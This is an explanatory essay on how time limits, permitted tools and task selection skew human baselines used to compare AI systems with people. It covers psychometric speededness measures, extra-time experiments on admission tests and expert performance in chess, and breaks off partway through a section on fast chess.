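# How time limits and test conditions distort human baselines in AI evaluations

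## What a human baseline is and what claims rest on it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. AI developers and outside researchers run many systems on the same benchmark to rank them and follow progress from year to year. A score alone is hard to interpret, because a system that gets 70 percent of the questions right may be very capable, or the questions may be easy. So researchers often give the tasks to people too. A human baseline is the measured performance of a defined group of people on those tasks under stated conditions, and a baseliner is a person recruited to attempt the tasks for this purpose. Reports that AI has reached "human level" at something are usually based on such a baseline.

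Headlines comparing AI with people tend to leave out the conditions under which the people were tested. In a competition that ended in 2016, the best algorithms for finding breast cancer in lymph-node slides beat eleven pathologists who had about two hours for 129 slides, but did only about as well as one pathologist who spent about thirty hours on the same slides. Either comparison alone gives the wrong idea of what the algorithms could do.

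Conditions still vary widely. Participants in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a benchmark of short problems that most people should find easy, worked at their own pace with pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, and had no calculator, web search or AI. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests skills relevant to biosecurity, participants had up to five hours for each challenge and could use anything on the internet except, generally, AI. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) set a soft limit of four hours and let participants use an AI coding assistant running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8. The AI agent they were compared with also ran on Opus 4.8, so the benchmark compared the model working alone with the same model directed by a person. The stronger of the two participants outperformed the agent on most tasks. This comparison is reasonable, and probably closer to how engineers now work than a test without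 AI, but readers who see only "human score" in a table won't guess that the participants used AI.

The choice of tasks also affects a human baseline. Four people attempted each of 315 candidate tasks for *Humanity's First Exam*, and 80.3 percent of their answers were right. The makers then dropped every task that fewer than three of the four had solved, along with some others. On the remaining 136 tasks, 90.8 percent of the same people's answers were right, an increase due entirely to the selection of tasks. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) object to the "human average" on similar grounds, because it mixes the difficulty of the problems with the choice of people, who are often picked for convenience, such as graduate students, collaborators or crowdworkers.

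### Four claims that sound alike

"The system outperforms humans" can mean at least four things:

1. It beats typical workers in routine practice.
2. It beats experts at their best.
3. It beats the best human or team.
4. It beats humans at equal cost.

A hospital deciding whether to buy a system mostly wants to know how it compares with the staff on an ordinary working day. It needs a routine baseline, which measures people who do the job with the time and tools they normally have. If staff normally work under time pressure, the baseline participants should too. Taking away resources they have at work spoils the baseline. Nori and colleagues reported in 2025 that an AI system correctly diagnosed 80 to 85.5 percent of 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, against an average of 20 percent for 21 physicians. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*,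 point out that the cases were extreme, that the physicians were generalists, and that the study denied them search engines and advice from colleagues. Few doctors practise like that, so the result is weak evidence of how the system compares with doctors in routine care. It is also weak evidence of how it compares with experts at their best, since a specialist with a library might have done far better.

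A claim about experts at their best requires a best-effort baseline, in which people have ample time, suitable tools and strong reasons to do well. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) built one in *TasteVal*, which tests judgement in AI research. The participant, human or model, decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate AI agent writes the code. They recruited 24 baseliners with research experience directly related to the tasks and paid each of them to study the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip, spread over at most 120 hours by the clock, and the best human attempt on each task became the baseline. The main measure is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the computing time the model needed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence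 interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so on these tasks it beat strong experts who were trying hard. However, the experts could not use AI to plan experiments or interpret results, and an expert who could might be harder to beat.

When 24 people are divided among eight tasks, the best attempt on each task is the best of about three people's, so beating it doesn't show that a system can beat the best human. A larger sample would probably include someone better, though it is hard to say how much better. Partly for this reason, in Google DeepMind's framework *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) rate a system by the percentage of sampled people it outperforms and are wary of comparing it with the top scorer. They add that even a system at the 99th percentile would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample covers the full range of human ability.

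A contest that the strongest people already enter is a better source for a best-human baseline, provided the baseline is the winner's score. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) compares an AI solver with the average contestant at the International Olympiad in Informatics and with the average gold medallist, gold medallists being roughly the top twelfth. Neither average is the winner's score, and the contestants are school pupils, so neither measures the best human performance. Similarly, the Google DeepMind system that scored 35 of 42 points within the human time limit at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad met the gold-medal standard, which a fair number of pupils reach every year.

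When people normally do a task in teams, AI has to be compared with a team, or with a record that many people have built up. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, started its AI agents from the 78th record in the NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. That record was about 86 seconds. But some contributors have had help from AI, so a public record is no longer sure to be a human one.

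Unlike the other claims, a claim about equal cost can't be settled by a single human score, because it depends on how the human score rises with spending. If *s*<sub>H</sub>(*x*) is the score people reach after spending *x* dollars and *s*<sub>A</sub>(*x*) is the score the AI agent reaches, the claim is that *s*<sub>A</sub>(*x*) is greater than *s*<sub>H</sub>(*x*), which may be true at one budget and false at another. Margondai and colleagues report a similar pattern, with time in place of money, on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from 2024. The best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but with 32 hours the people scored twice as high as the agents.

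METR calls the budget at which the two curves cross the "expenditure horizon". On the speedrun, interviews with two prolific contributors suggested that a further 1 percent improvement took about 16 hours of work, or $2,400. Based on that estimate, which METR describes as highly uncertain, the agents' horizons ranged from $0 to about $3,000. At budgets above the horizon, people were better value for money. The agents used models from mid-2026, and stronger ones have come out since. If agents come to lead at every budget, the curves will no longer cross. In a later survey of such measures, METR (2026) notes that in that case one can still divide the human cost of reaching a fixed score by the agent's cost.

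Equal conditions do not guarantee equal cost. Jaffe and Sherburn gave people and models the same computing budget, yet an average run cost $9,123 with a human expert and $282 with Opus 5.5. At equal cost, about thirty times as much could have been spent on the model's run, so their result probably understates how well the model would do at equal cost. Cost comparisons can also err in the model's favor. A much-repeated claim based on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, is that models do such tasks a hundred times more cheaply than people. According to Margondai and colleagues, that figure counts only the cost of running the model and leaves out the work of specifying the task, checking the result and putting it to use.

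### Performance and competence

The gap between a routine baseline and a best-effort one reflects an older distinction in linguistics and psychology between competence, which is what someone knows or is able to do, and performance, which is what they actually do on a given occasion. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applied this distinction to AI. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a slip but still knows the past tense of "swim". Babies drop their toys as if they didn't understand gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface, so they may drop things because of poor motor control rather than a lack of understanding.

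Removing an unfair obstacle from a test does not always close the gap in performance. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers never learn to speak, perhaps only because their vocal tracts are unsuited to speech. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it more likely that chimpanzees and humans really do differ in linguistic competence.

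Firestone was mainly concerned with fairness to machines. Image classifiers sometimes give bizarre answers, and many researchers took these as proof that the systems process images very differently from people. But a classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels too, they picked the machine's odd answers more often than chance would predict. Firestone recommends putting human limits on the machine, putting machine limits on the human, or, where neither makes sense, giving each a version of the task that suits it.

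The same reasoning applies to a low human score. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from 2023, experts with doctorates scored 65 percent, or 74 percent after discounting mistakes they identified themselves. A system that scored 70 percent would have been "above expert level" by the first figure but not by the second. Frontier models passed both figures within about a year, so the choice between them soon stopped mattering on this test.

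Which figure should count depends on the claim. A claim about routine practice should use a baseline that includes slips, such as a tumour a doctor misses in a hurry, because they affect the patient. A claim that machines can do something people cannot is about competence, which nobody can observe directly. A best-effort baseline approximates competence by removing as many obstacles as possible, but this can go too far. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes a bias called "anthropofabulation", which means scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of what humans can do. The higher GPQA figure may reflect this bias unless the models get the same chance to take back their mistakes.

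### Speed and accuracy

Time constrains performance in nearly every human baseline. The same person, with the same skill, makes more errors when working faster, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. Typists, for example, make more mistakes when they type faster than is comfortable, and most of those mistakes go away when they slow down.

*The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) traces the study of this tradeoff in decision-making back to 1911, when Henmon had people judge which of two lines was longer and found that accuracy varied with the time they took. Most researchers now think that a person gathers evidence in small, noisy pieces and answers once the total passes a threshold. Raising the threshold slows the answer but lets the noise average out, so a few misleading pieces are less likely to make it wrong. People can shift the threshold to suit their instructions,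 the rewards or a deadline. An average taken at one pace is therefore, in Heitz's words, "only a snapshot of performance", and it reflects both the difficulty of the task and the strategy people adopted. *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models* concludes that neither speed nor accuracy is a direct measure of a person's ability.

Much of this evidence comes from simple choices that take a second or less. In a five-hour programming task, extra time lets people try a second approach or run a test, as well as look more carefully. The effect is presumably in the same direction, but the laboratory results don't show how large it is for such tasks. They are still a reason to check, for any baseline, whether the time limit made people hurry or stopped some from finishing (a speeded test), or whether everyone had time to attempt everything (a power test).

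### The order of decisions

Anyone building a human baseline has to settle the claim, the time allowed, the people, the tools, the pay, the AI system's test conditions and the report, and it helps to do so in that order.

Researchers have to decide what claim a baseline will support before they measure it, because good measurement cannot make up for the wrong comparison. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter, describes a hypothetical coding benchmark with very stable rankings whose top models had seen the solutions in training. The scores are reproducible, but the conclusion that the models can code is false. A human baseline can fail in a similar way if researchers time fifty students carefully and then use the precise result to support a claim about surgeons.

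The next step is to set the time limit, which comes before recruitment because the hours required affect who will agree to take part. For a claim about routine practice, participants should get as much time as the job allows. For a claim about experts at their best, they should get enough that more time would hardly help. The claim also determines whom to recruit. Burnell and colleagues want a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education because they are studying the range of human ability, whereas Jaffe and Sherburn needed specialists. Participants should have the tools such people would use for the purpose, so researchers must now always decide whether to allow AI assistants.

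Baseliners' pay depends on who they are and how many hours they work, and the terms of payment matter as well as the amount. *ABC-Bench* paid baseliners on completion of each challenge and told them that the time they reported would not change their pay, which removed one reason to misreport their time.

Only then do researchers have something definite to match the machine's conditions to. Those who borrow scores from an existing contest have to work in the reverse order, because the organisers have already set the conditions for the human contestants. In the informatics olympiad comparison, contestants had five hours a day for three tasks, while the AI solver had one response per run. The study reports this difference alongside the scores.

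Reporting the baseline is the last step, but the report is worth drafting before anyone attempts a task. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Under it, evaluators should describe the baseliners and how they were recruited, and report their scores, any differences from the AI's test, and how the evaluators elicited their performance. The standard was written partly in response to company reports that put a model "above human average" without making clear how expert those humans were.

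## Speeded tests and power tests

Psychologists were arguing about time limits long before anyone compared people with machines, and much of their vocabulary comes from Harold Gulliksen's *Theory of Mental Tests* (1950). Gulliksen split a person's errors into two kinds. If *W* is the number of items the person answers wrongly and *U* is the number they have not attempted when time runs out, the error score is

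*E* = *W* + *U*

A pure power test has no time limit, so everybody attempts every item and the number of unattempted items (*U*) is zero. In a pure speed test, the items are so easy that nobody gets one wrong, so the number of wrong answers (*W*) is zero and people differ only in how far they get. *Conceptual Issues in Response-Time Modeling* (van der Linden, 2009) treats every actual test as a mixture of the two, because no item is so easy that everyone is certain to get it right.

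Suppose a test has 40 equally hard items and a 60-minute limit. The people taking it need 2 minutes per item and correctly answer 80 percent of the items they reach. They answer 24 items correctly and 6 wrongly and leave 10 blank, so they score 60 percent. With another 20 minutes, they would finish the test and, at the same accuracy, score 80 percent. An AI model that scores 70 percent is ten points above them with the limit and ten points below them without it. The model answers every item, so it misses items only by answering wrongly, whereas 10 of the 16 items the people miss under the limit are ones they did not reach.

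Dividing correct answers by attempted items would give 80 percent directly, but this correction works here only because the items are equally hard. Many tests put the hardest items last. If people would get only half of the last ten right, their untimed score would be 29 out of 40, or 72.5 percent, which is still slightly higher than the model's score.

To measure how speeded a test is, Gulliksen looked at how much people differ from one another. The index is *S*<sub>U</sub>/*S*<sub>E</sub>, the standard deviation of unattempted items across test-takers divided by the standard deviation of their error scores. It equals 0 for a pure power test and 1 for a pure speed test, and Gulliksen took anything below 0.10 to mean that a test mainly measures power. In between, the index is hard to read, as Daniel Jurich explains in the history that opens Margolis and Feinberg's *Integrating Timing Considerations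 to Improve Testing Practices* (2020). The spread of *E* also depends on *r*<sub>WU</sub>, the correlation between wrong and unattempted items:

*S*<sub>E</sub><sup>2</sup> = *S*<sub>W</sub><sup>2</sup> + *S*<sub>U</sub><sup>2</sup> + 2*r*<sub>WU</sub>*S*<sub>W</sub>*S*<sub>U</sub>

People who get further have more chances to be wrong, so the correlation can be negative, and the index can then exceed 1. Gulliksen suggested checking the index against *S*<sub>W</sub>/*S*<sub>E</sub>, but when the index is 0.75, that ratio can be anywhere from 0.25 to 1.75, so the two may lead to opposite conclusions.

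A more important weakness for human baselines is that Gulliksen's index can miss the effect of a time limit when everyone works at the same pace. In the 40-item example, everyone would then leave exactly 10 items blank, so the standard deviation of *U* would be zero. The index would also be zero, the value for a pure power test, even though the limit lowers everyone's score by 20 percentage points. A simpler measure that Stafford proposed in 1971, total unattempted items divided by total errors, detects the effect. In this example it is 10/16, or 0.625.

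### The rule of thumb and its weakness

Few test developers used any of these indices. A rule from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation behind the GRE, the general admission test for graduate schools, caught on instead. Swineford, a psychometrician at ETS, recorded it in a 1956 manual. A test counts as unspeeded if almost everyone reaches 75 percent of the items and at least 80 percent of people reach the last one. Swineford admitted that these figures were arbitrary. The 80 percent figure was already a general assumption in 1949, when Swineford applied it to the ten sections of the Law School Admission Test and found that only five met it. On two sections, fewer than half the candidates reached the end. Cintron (2021) reports in *Methods for Measuring Speededness* that testing programmes still use rules of this kind.

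Everyone in the 40-item example reaches item 30, which is exactly 75 percent of the test, but no one reaches item 40, so the test correctly fails the rule. It fails only because they leave the last ten items blank, and people who have had any coaching don't do that. When a blank and a wrong answer both score zero, filling in the remaining answers in the last half-minute can raise the score but not lower it. The College Board, which owns the SAT college admission test, advises candidates to do this. If each item has four options, ten blind guesses add 2.5 correct answers on average. The score rises to about 66 percent, everyone has now "reached" the last item, and the test passes as unspeeded. Stafford's measure also drops to zero.

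Myers (1952), in *The Factorial Composition and Validity of Differently Speeded Tests*, warned that some of the people who finish a speeded test may have answered before they had worked the problem out. Paper answer sheets could not show whether this had happened, but computers can record how long each answer takes. In 1995 Deborah Schnipke examined the response times of 7,218 people on two sections of the GRE and found many answers that came too fast for anyone to have considered the question. These answers were right about as often as chance would predict. On a few items as many as 20 percent of people guessed in this way, yet at least 97 percent of people had reached the three-quarter mark in both sections, so by the ETS rule neither section looked speeded. Some people had also guessed early on, apparently to save time for later questions.

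Hurrying is even harder to detect than guessing. Harik and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned candidates for a medical licensing examination to sections with more or fewer questions. Those with more questions did worse even on questions near the beginning, when they still had plenty of time left. They had evidently worked out the pace they needed and kept to it. In the 40-item example, people who did the same would spend 90 seconds on each item and finish the test. If hurrying lowered their score to 65 percent, they would still leave no blanks and make no blind guesses, so a researcher who looked only for unattempted items would conclude that the time limit had not lowered their score.

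### Ranking people and measuring their level

Test designers could accept such crude checks partly because they cared mainly about how a test ranked people. In the 1920s Charles Spearman and others held that speed and ability are so closely related that a time limit hardly matters. Ruch and Koerth's 1923 experiment seemed to confirm this. They gave the US Army's Alpha intelligence test to 122 people, who wrote in black pencil for the standard time, in blue for the same time again and in red for as long as they liked. Scores at the standard time correlated 0.966 with scores at double time and 0.945 with untimed scores. Davidson and Carroll objected in 1945 that the untimed score includes every answer from the timed part, except any the person changed, which raises the correlation. They analysed timed scores, untimed scores and completion times, and found that timed scores reflected two separate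 factors, power and speed.

Cronbach and Warrington (1951) got round the overlap by using two parallel forms of a test, A and B, and giving each form both with a time limit (t) and without one (p, for power). Their index is

1 − (*r*<sub>At,Bp</sub> × *r*<sub>Ap,Bt</sub>) / (*r*<sub>At,Bt</sub> × *r*<sub>Ap,Bp</sub>)

where each *r* is a correlation across people. For example, *r*<sub>At,Bp</sub> is the correlation between timed scores on form A and untimed scores on form B. Two forms never agree perfectly, even under the same conditions, and the bottom of the fraction allows for this ordinary disagreement. The top measures how well the forms agree when one has a limit and the other does not. If the limit makes no difference to who does well, the fraction is 1 and the index is 0. If the correlations under the same conditions are both 0.9 and the mixed ones are both 0.8, the index is 1 − 0.64/0.81,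 or about 0.21. Roughly a fifth of the stable differences between people under the limit would then be unrelated to the differences between them without it.

Researchers seldom used this index because it requires the same people to sit two forms of a test under two sets of conditions. Cronbach and Warrington call a test completely unspeeded when extra time would alter "no subject's standing". This definition concerns rank, and correlations suit it because they stay the same when everyone's score falls by the same amount or in the same proportion. Suppose again that everyone in the 40-item test works at 2 minutes an item, but that they differ in accuracy. The time limit lowers the score of someone who gets 80 percent right from 32 to 24, and the score of someone who gets 60 percent right from 24 to 18. Everyone loses a quarter of their score but, chance aside, keeps their place, so the index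 is zero.

This answer is right for a university that wants the best hundred applicants but wrong for a comparison with a machine, because the machine did not lose a quarter of its score. Michael Kane, in another chapter of Margolis and Feinberg, defines a person's "time-limit error" as the difference between their score with unlimited time and their score under the limit. The average of this error over a population does not affect how people compare with each other, but it matters when testers compare scores with a fixed standard such as a pass mark. An AI system's score is a fixed standard in this sense. If people average *H*<sub>t</sub> with the limit and *H*<sub>p</sub> without it, any system that scores between the two will beat the timed baseline and lose to the untimed one. Every index that depends on ranking can be zero even when the gap between *H*<sub>t</sub> and *H*<sub>p</sub>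 is 20 points.

Kane doesn't think the average error is usually a serious problem in examinations, because testers who know its size can lower the pass mark to compensate. Researchers could correct a human baseline in the same way. They would first have to measure the error, either by testing the same people with and without the time limit, in varied order, or by randomly assigning each person to one condition.

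Gonthier (2023), *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?*, gave 295 French undergraduates 18 problems from Raven's matrices, in which the person picks the figure that completes a pattern. One group had no time limit, one had 20 minutes and one had 10 minutes, and an on-screen clock showed the timed groups how long they had left. The 20-minute limit was generous, since students without a limit took 12 minutes on average and nearly all of them finished within 20. The 20-minute group failed to reach only 4 of its 1,782 items (0.22 percent). Even so, its accuracy was 0.35 standard deviations lower than the untimed group's, which puts its average member at about the 36th percentile of the untimed group.

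The 10-minute group scored even lower, at 0.59 standard deviations below the untimed group, or roughly the 28th percentile. Yet 84 of its 99 members reached the last item and 97 reached the three-quarter mark, so this limit also roughly satisfies the ETS rule. An index based on ranking probably wouldn't have shown the loss either, because accuracy fell by about the same amount for weaker and stronger students.

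The timed students hurried from the first problem and finished early, with the 20-minute group using only about half its time. Gonthier points out that they couldn't know how hard the later problems would be, so it was reasonable to save time early. Hurrying doesn't fully explain their lower accuracy, because among students who spent equally long on a problem, those with a limit were still less accurate. The clock may have worried them or led them to reason less carefully, but this is a guess, since the study did not measure anxiety. Gonthier suggests telling participants how long most people need, which might prevent some needless rushing, though the study did not test this. The students were taking part for course credit, and a well-paid professional with several hours for a task might react less strongly to a clock. Still, researchers can't assume that a time limit did not lower scores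 just because nearly everyone finished.

### How much extra time adds

The largest experiments on extra time come from admission tests. Every SAT contained one unscored section, which candidates could not identify, and in 2000 and 2001 Bridgeman, Trapani and Curley used it to test the effect of extra time. The section always lasted 30 minutes, so they varied the number of questions. Some candidates had the normal number, and others had few enough to allow one and a quarter or one and a half times as long per question. More than 8,000 people took each version, and the comparison used only the questions that all versions shared.

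Bridgeman reports in Margolis and Feinberg that the extra time raised verbal scores by less than 7 points on a scale from 200 to 800. The effect was just as small on one of the mathematics forms. On the other, which had ordinary multiple-choice questions, moderately high scorers gained about 30 points in the first year and 20 in the second. The weakest candidates gained almost nothing, and some groups of them lost points. The SAT then deducted marks for wrong answers, so these candidates could lose marks by using the extra time to attempt hard questions they would otherwise have left blank and choosing tempting wrong options. In a similar experiment on the GRE, volunteers with one and a half times the usual time gained about 7 points on both the verbal and the quantitative sections.

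These small effects are evidence against assuming that removing a time limit will transform human scores. But the tests' designers had tried to allow enough time, and candidates given one and a half times the usual limit were still timed. Results on some individual questions also changed more than the total scores suggest. On one SAT mathematics question, well before the end of the section, 51 percent of candidates answered correctly with the normal time and 61 percent with the most time. On a reading question in a trial of the computerised ACT, another college admission test, the share rose from 50 to about 65 percent. If a benchmark consisted largely of questions like these, extra time could easily change whether a model close to the human average scored above or below it.

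A former section of the GRE shows how a tighter limit can distort scores. It contained logic puzzles, such as arranging six violinists over six days under several conditions, and its designers kept the limit strict because they assumed that almost anyone could solve such puzzles given enough time. A question typically took about two minutes, but half the candidates had less than six minutes left for the last six questions, and a quarter had less than two. The computer chose each question according to how the candidate had done so far and heavily penalised wrong answers to easy questions, so four or five unlucky guesses at the end could lower a score by hundreds of points. Strong candidates were at least as likely to run short of time as weak ones, because the computer gave them puzzles with more conditions. ETS eventually replaced the section with an essay.

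The results of one experiment can't be used to correct scores on another test, because the pattern of gains from extra time varies too much. On SAT mathematics, extra time helped moderately strong candidates most. Weaker candidates for a medical licence gained most in a randomised experiment by the US National Board of Medical Examiners, which motivated the conference behind Margolis and Feinberg. In Gonthier's study, ability made little difference to the gain. The only safe way to find out how much a time limit has lowered a particular group's scores on a particular set of tasks is to give some of the group more time.

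### What response times can add

A researcher who can't run a second group can still record how long people take over each item. The difficulty is that time alone does not measure how fast someone works. In an example from van der Linden, one person takes 9 seconds to add 375 and 229, and another takes 13 seconds to add 375, 229, 58 and 79. The second person took longer but may well have worked faster, because there was more to do. Van der Linden therefore defines speed as in physics, with the amount of work in place of distance. Speed is the work an item requires divided by the time the person takes, so time is work divided by speed. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction, and adding a term for chance gives the full model:

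ln *T*<sub>ij</sub> = β<sub>i</sub> − τ<sub>j</sub> + ε<sub>i</sub>, where ε<sub>i</sub> ~ *N*(0, 1/α<sub>i</sub><sup>2</sup>)

The symbols have these meanings:

- *T*<sub>ij</sub> is the time that person *j* takes on item *i*, and ln is the natural logarithm. Response times bunch together at the short end and trail off into a long tail of slow ones, and taking logarithms makes them roughly symmetrical.
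- β<sub>i</sub> is the item's time intensity, or how much work it takes.
- τ<sub>j</sub> is the person's speed. A higher value means shorter times on every item.
- ε<sub>i</sub> is chance variation, which follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero.
- α<sub>i</sub> is the item's discrimination. The standard deviation of the chance variation is 1/α<sub>i</sub>, so when α<sub>i</sub> is large, times stay close to what the model predicts and the item separates fast people from slow ones more sharply.

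Suppose β is 4.79, with time in seconds, α is 2 and a person's speed τ is 0. The typical time on the item is then *e*<sup>4.79</sup>, or about 120 seconds, and about two-thirds of attempts by people of that speed will take between 73 and 198 seconds. The long tail raises the average to about 136 seconds, so 40 such items would take this person about 91 minutes on average. An 80-minute limit, based on the typical two minutes an item, would usually be too short. A slower person, with τ = −0.3, would need about 122 minutes on average.

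Van der Linden (2006), in *A lognormal model for response times on test items*, fitted the model to response times on one test from the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery, a set of tests used by the US military. The model matched the data very well, but a version without logarithms could not reproduce the long tail of slow responses. The model assumes that each person keeps a steady pace. In later work on an accountancy examination, he and his colleagues found this to be nearly true. Candidates slowed down at the start, by at most 1.3 seconds on questions that took about a minute.

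Accuracy has a separate model, in which a person's ability and an item's difficulty replace speed and time intensity. The two sums above differ considerably in time intensity but hardly at all in difficulty, since anyone who can add three-digit numbers can also add a couple of two-digit ones. Faster people tend to be more able on some tests and less able on others. Van der Linden reports a correlation between speed and ability of 0.30 on the accountancy examination, −0.25 on the quantitative section of a business-school admission test and −0.65 on a test of knowledge about the natural world. He attributes this to able people managing their time better, speeding up when a limit is tight and slowing down when they have time to spare. If so, a researcher cannot identify the strongest baseliners by who finishes first.

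The model can predict how long people need at the pace they have chosen, but not what pace they would choose under a different time limit or how accurate they would then be. On the same problems, Gonthier's students averaged 12 minutes with no limit, 10 minutes with a 20-minute limit and 8 minutes with a 10-minute limit. A human baseline timed only under the 10-minute limit would therefore underestimate how long people take without one.

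Researchers can also use response times to impose a time limit after the fact. People work without a deadline, and the researcher later picks a cut-off and rescores their answers. Kyllonen and Zu (2016), in *Use of Response Time for Measuring Cognitive Ability*, describe three ways of doing this. Suppose the cut-off is 60 seconds and somebody gives a correct answer after 70. "Time" scoring depends only on whether the answer came before the cut-off, so this one gets 0. "Time-accuracy" scoring gives a 1 only to answers that are both correct and in time, so it also gives this one 0. "Accuracy" scoring treats the late answer as missing and uses only the person's remaining answers.

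Partchev, De Boeck and Steyer (2011), in *How Much Power and Speed Is Measured in This Test?*, tried all three scoring methods on a test of verbal analogies. Time scoring measured the same speed trait at every cut-off, and accuracy scoring measured the same power trait. Time-accuracy scores mostly reflected power at generous cut-offs, but came to reflect speed as the cut-off tightened.

Evaluators who have records of long human attempts and want "the human score at one hour" will also naturally use time-accuracy scoring. They count the people who had succeeded by then and treat everyone else as having failed. The finding on verbal analogies may not carry over to longer tasks, but if it does, a baseline with such a short cut-off mainly measures speed. It probably also understates what people could do if they knew they had only an hour, since the people recorded had no reason to hurry or settle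 for a simpler solution.

### The argument over time limits

Some researchers want to abolish most time limits. The best-known argument for this is a 2020 article by the psychologist Morton Ann Gernsbacher, with Soicher and Becker-Blease. According to a summary by Woolf, of the MacPherson Institute, they argue that tests with time limits are less valid, reliable, inclusive and equitable than tests without them, and that a test of knowledge should therefore have none. *The myth that slow test‐takers are worse students* (Weiner, Park and colleagues, 2026), which Gernsbacher co-wrote, applies the argument to medical examinations.

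Weiner and colleagues' main evidence is that when everyone has enough time, the students who hand in their papers last do about as well, on average, as those who hand them in first. Speed is therefore a poor measure of knowledge, and stopping the test early makes slow students look less able than they are. Extra time now goes to people with a documented disability, which favors affluent families because they can more easily obtain the documents. Weiner and colleagues propose giving everyone the longest extension now available, usually double time, and offsetting some of the added time with shorter questions and fewer answer options.

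Defenders of time limits can argue that they save money, since test centres charge for the time, and that a common limit puts everyone under the same conditions. There is also some evidence that speeded tests predict grades better. Myers found that the figure-classification test that best predicted grades at the US Naval Academy was a moderately speeded one, which about 70 percent of candidates could finish. Lord (1953), in *Speeded Tests and Power Tests*, compared tests at three levels of speededness as predictors of course grades for 649 new students. The speeded tests predicted grades better in short testing sessions, and the power tests did in long ones. This is probably because a speeded test collects more answers in the same time, which matters less when a session is long enough to collect plenty with either kind of test.

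Neither study gives much support to time limits on human baselines. Predicting who will get better grades is a matter of ranking people, and a test can rank people well while understating what all of them can do. Myers also found that ability and speed were separate factors in the scores and that ability was the better predictor. In the SAT experiment, scores from the more and less speeded versions correlated equally well with high-school mathematics grades, which doesn't clearly support either side.

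The evidence that time limits make tests less reliable is weaker than the evidence that they make tests less valid. Partchev and colleagues found no loss of reliability as they tightened their cut-offs. In Gonthier's study, reliability remained acceptable under the 20-minute limit and fell below the usual standard under the 10-minute limit, but the drop in the reliability of accuracy scores was small enough to be due to chance.

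Supporters of limits also cite a 2015 study of American medical students. It compared 449 who had received extra time on the medical school admission test with 76,262 who had not, and found that those with extra time were less likely to pass their later licensing examinations and to graduate. Weiner and colleagues reply that the study had no information on whether the same students got extra time on the licensing examinations. One of them surveyed medical schools and found that the licensing examiners had refused extra time to more than half of the applicants who already had it at their school, and that over a third of those refused went on to fail. If many students in the 2015 study lost their extra time in this way, the result may reflect the later limits more than the students themselves. The students with extra time also differed from the others in having disabilities, so the comparison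 could not isolate the effect of time.

Much of this debate concerns fairness between candidates, which matters less when researchers only want a group average. The argument about validity applies to human baselines almost unchanged. If the claim isn't about speed, a time limit adds error to the human score. That error nearly always lowers the score, which favours the machine in the comparison.

Where speed is part of the job, leaving out the time limit causes an error in the other direction. Kane's examples are a pilot landing a plane, a surgeon operating and a lawyer who must decide at once whether to object. Weiner and colleagues likewise accept limits for simulations of emergencies such as cardiac arrest. But both distinguish doing such a task from answering written questions about it. Whoever schedules an exam decides how long candidates get for a question about strokes, whereas a doctor's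 time to treat one depends on the patient. Allowing 90 seconds per question on a medical benchmark therefore does not make its human score a measure of how doctors perform in an emergency.

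## How experts perform under time pressure

Most participants in the experiments on extra time were students or candidates for admission. Many human baselines rely on experts instead, and experts seem to need less time. A chess master often sees a good move at a glance, and an experienced doctor may suspect the right disease within a minute. A strict time limit distorts an expert baseline only to the extent that hurrying makes experts perform worse. If they perform much worse, the AI looks better than it is, and people are less likely to notice because an expert baseline looks demanding.

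Most of the evidence comes from chess, where ratings measure players' skill quite accurately and computers can judge their moves. There are also a few experiments on medical diagnosis. At first, the chess results seem to contradict the medical ones, and some of the chess results seem to contradict each other.

### Recognition and search

In one of psychology's two main accounts, expertise is mostly fast recognition. In 1946 the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot reported that world-class chess players did not examine many more moves than weaker experts, but focused on the promising ones much earlier. He judged that Max Euwe, a former world champion, understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes. Chase and Simon developed this idea in 1973, proposing that players remember a great many familiar groups of pieces, called chunks, and that seeing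 a chunk on the board brings suitable moves to mind.

The other account, which Dennis Holding defended in the 1980s, is that experts are mainly better at search. They work out what will follow a move, including the opponent's reply, and judge the resulting positions more accurately.

The accounts imply different effects of a time limit on a human baseline. Suppose that experts score 90 percent on a set of problems and novices score 60 percent when both have plenty of time. If expertise is mostly recognition, which takes seconds, a tight limit might leave the experts at 87 percent while the novices, who have to work everything out, drop to 45. If expertise is mostly search, the limit removes much of the experts' advantage, and they might drop to 72 percent and the novices to 52. An AI model that scores 80 percent would score below the time-limited experts in the first case and above them in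 the second.

Few researchers hold either view in a pure form. Gobet, in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, points out that in Chase and Simon's theory players recognise patterns in the positions they imagine as well as in the one on the board, so recognition guides the search. Gobet built a computer model of this process. With 150,000 chunks, roughly a grandmaster's store, the model drew 62 percent of the moves it considered while looking ahead from templates (large patterns with some variable parts), 23 percent from ordinary chunks and 15 percent from rules of thumb. A player who thinks this way will also play worse with less time, so the disagreement is about how much worse, and whether strong players lose more or less than weak ones.

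### Who loses more in fast chess

In classical tournament chess, players average around three minutes per move. Rapid chess allows less than 30 seconds per move, and blitz typically gives each player five minutes for the whole game.
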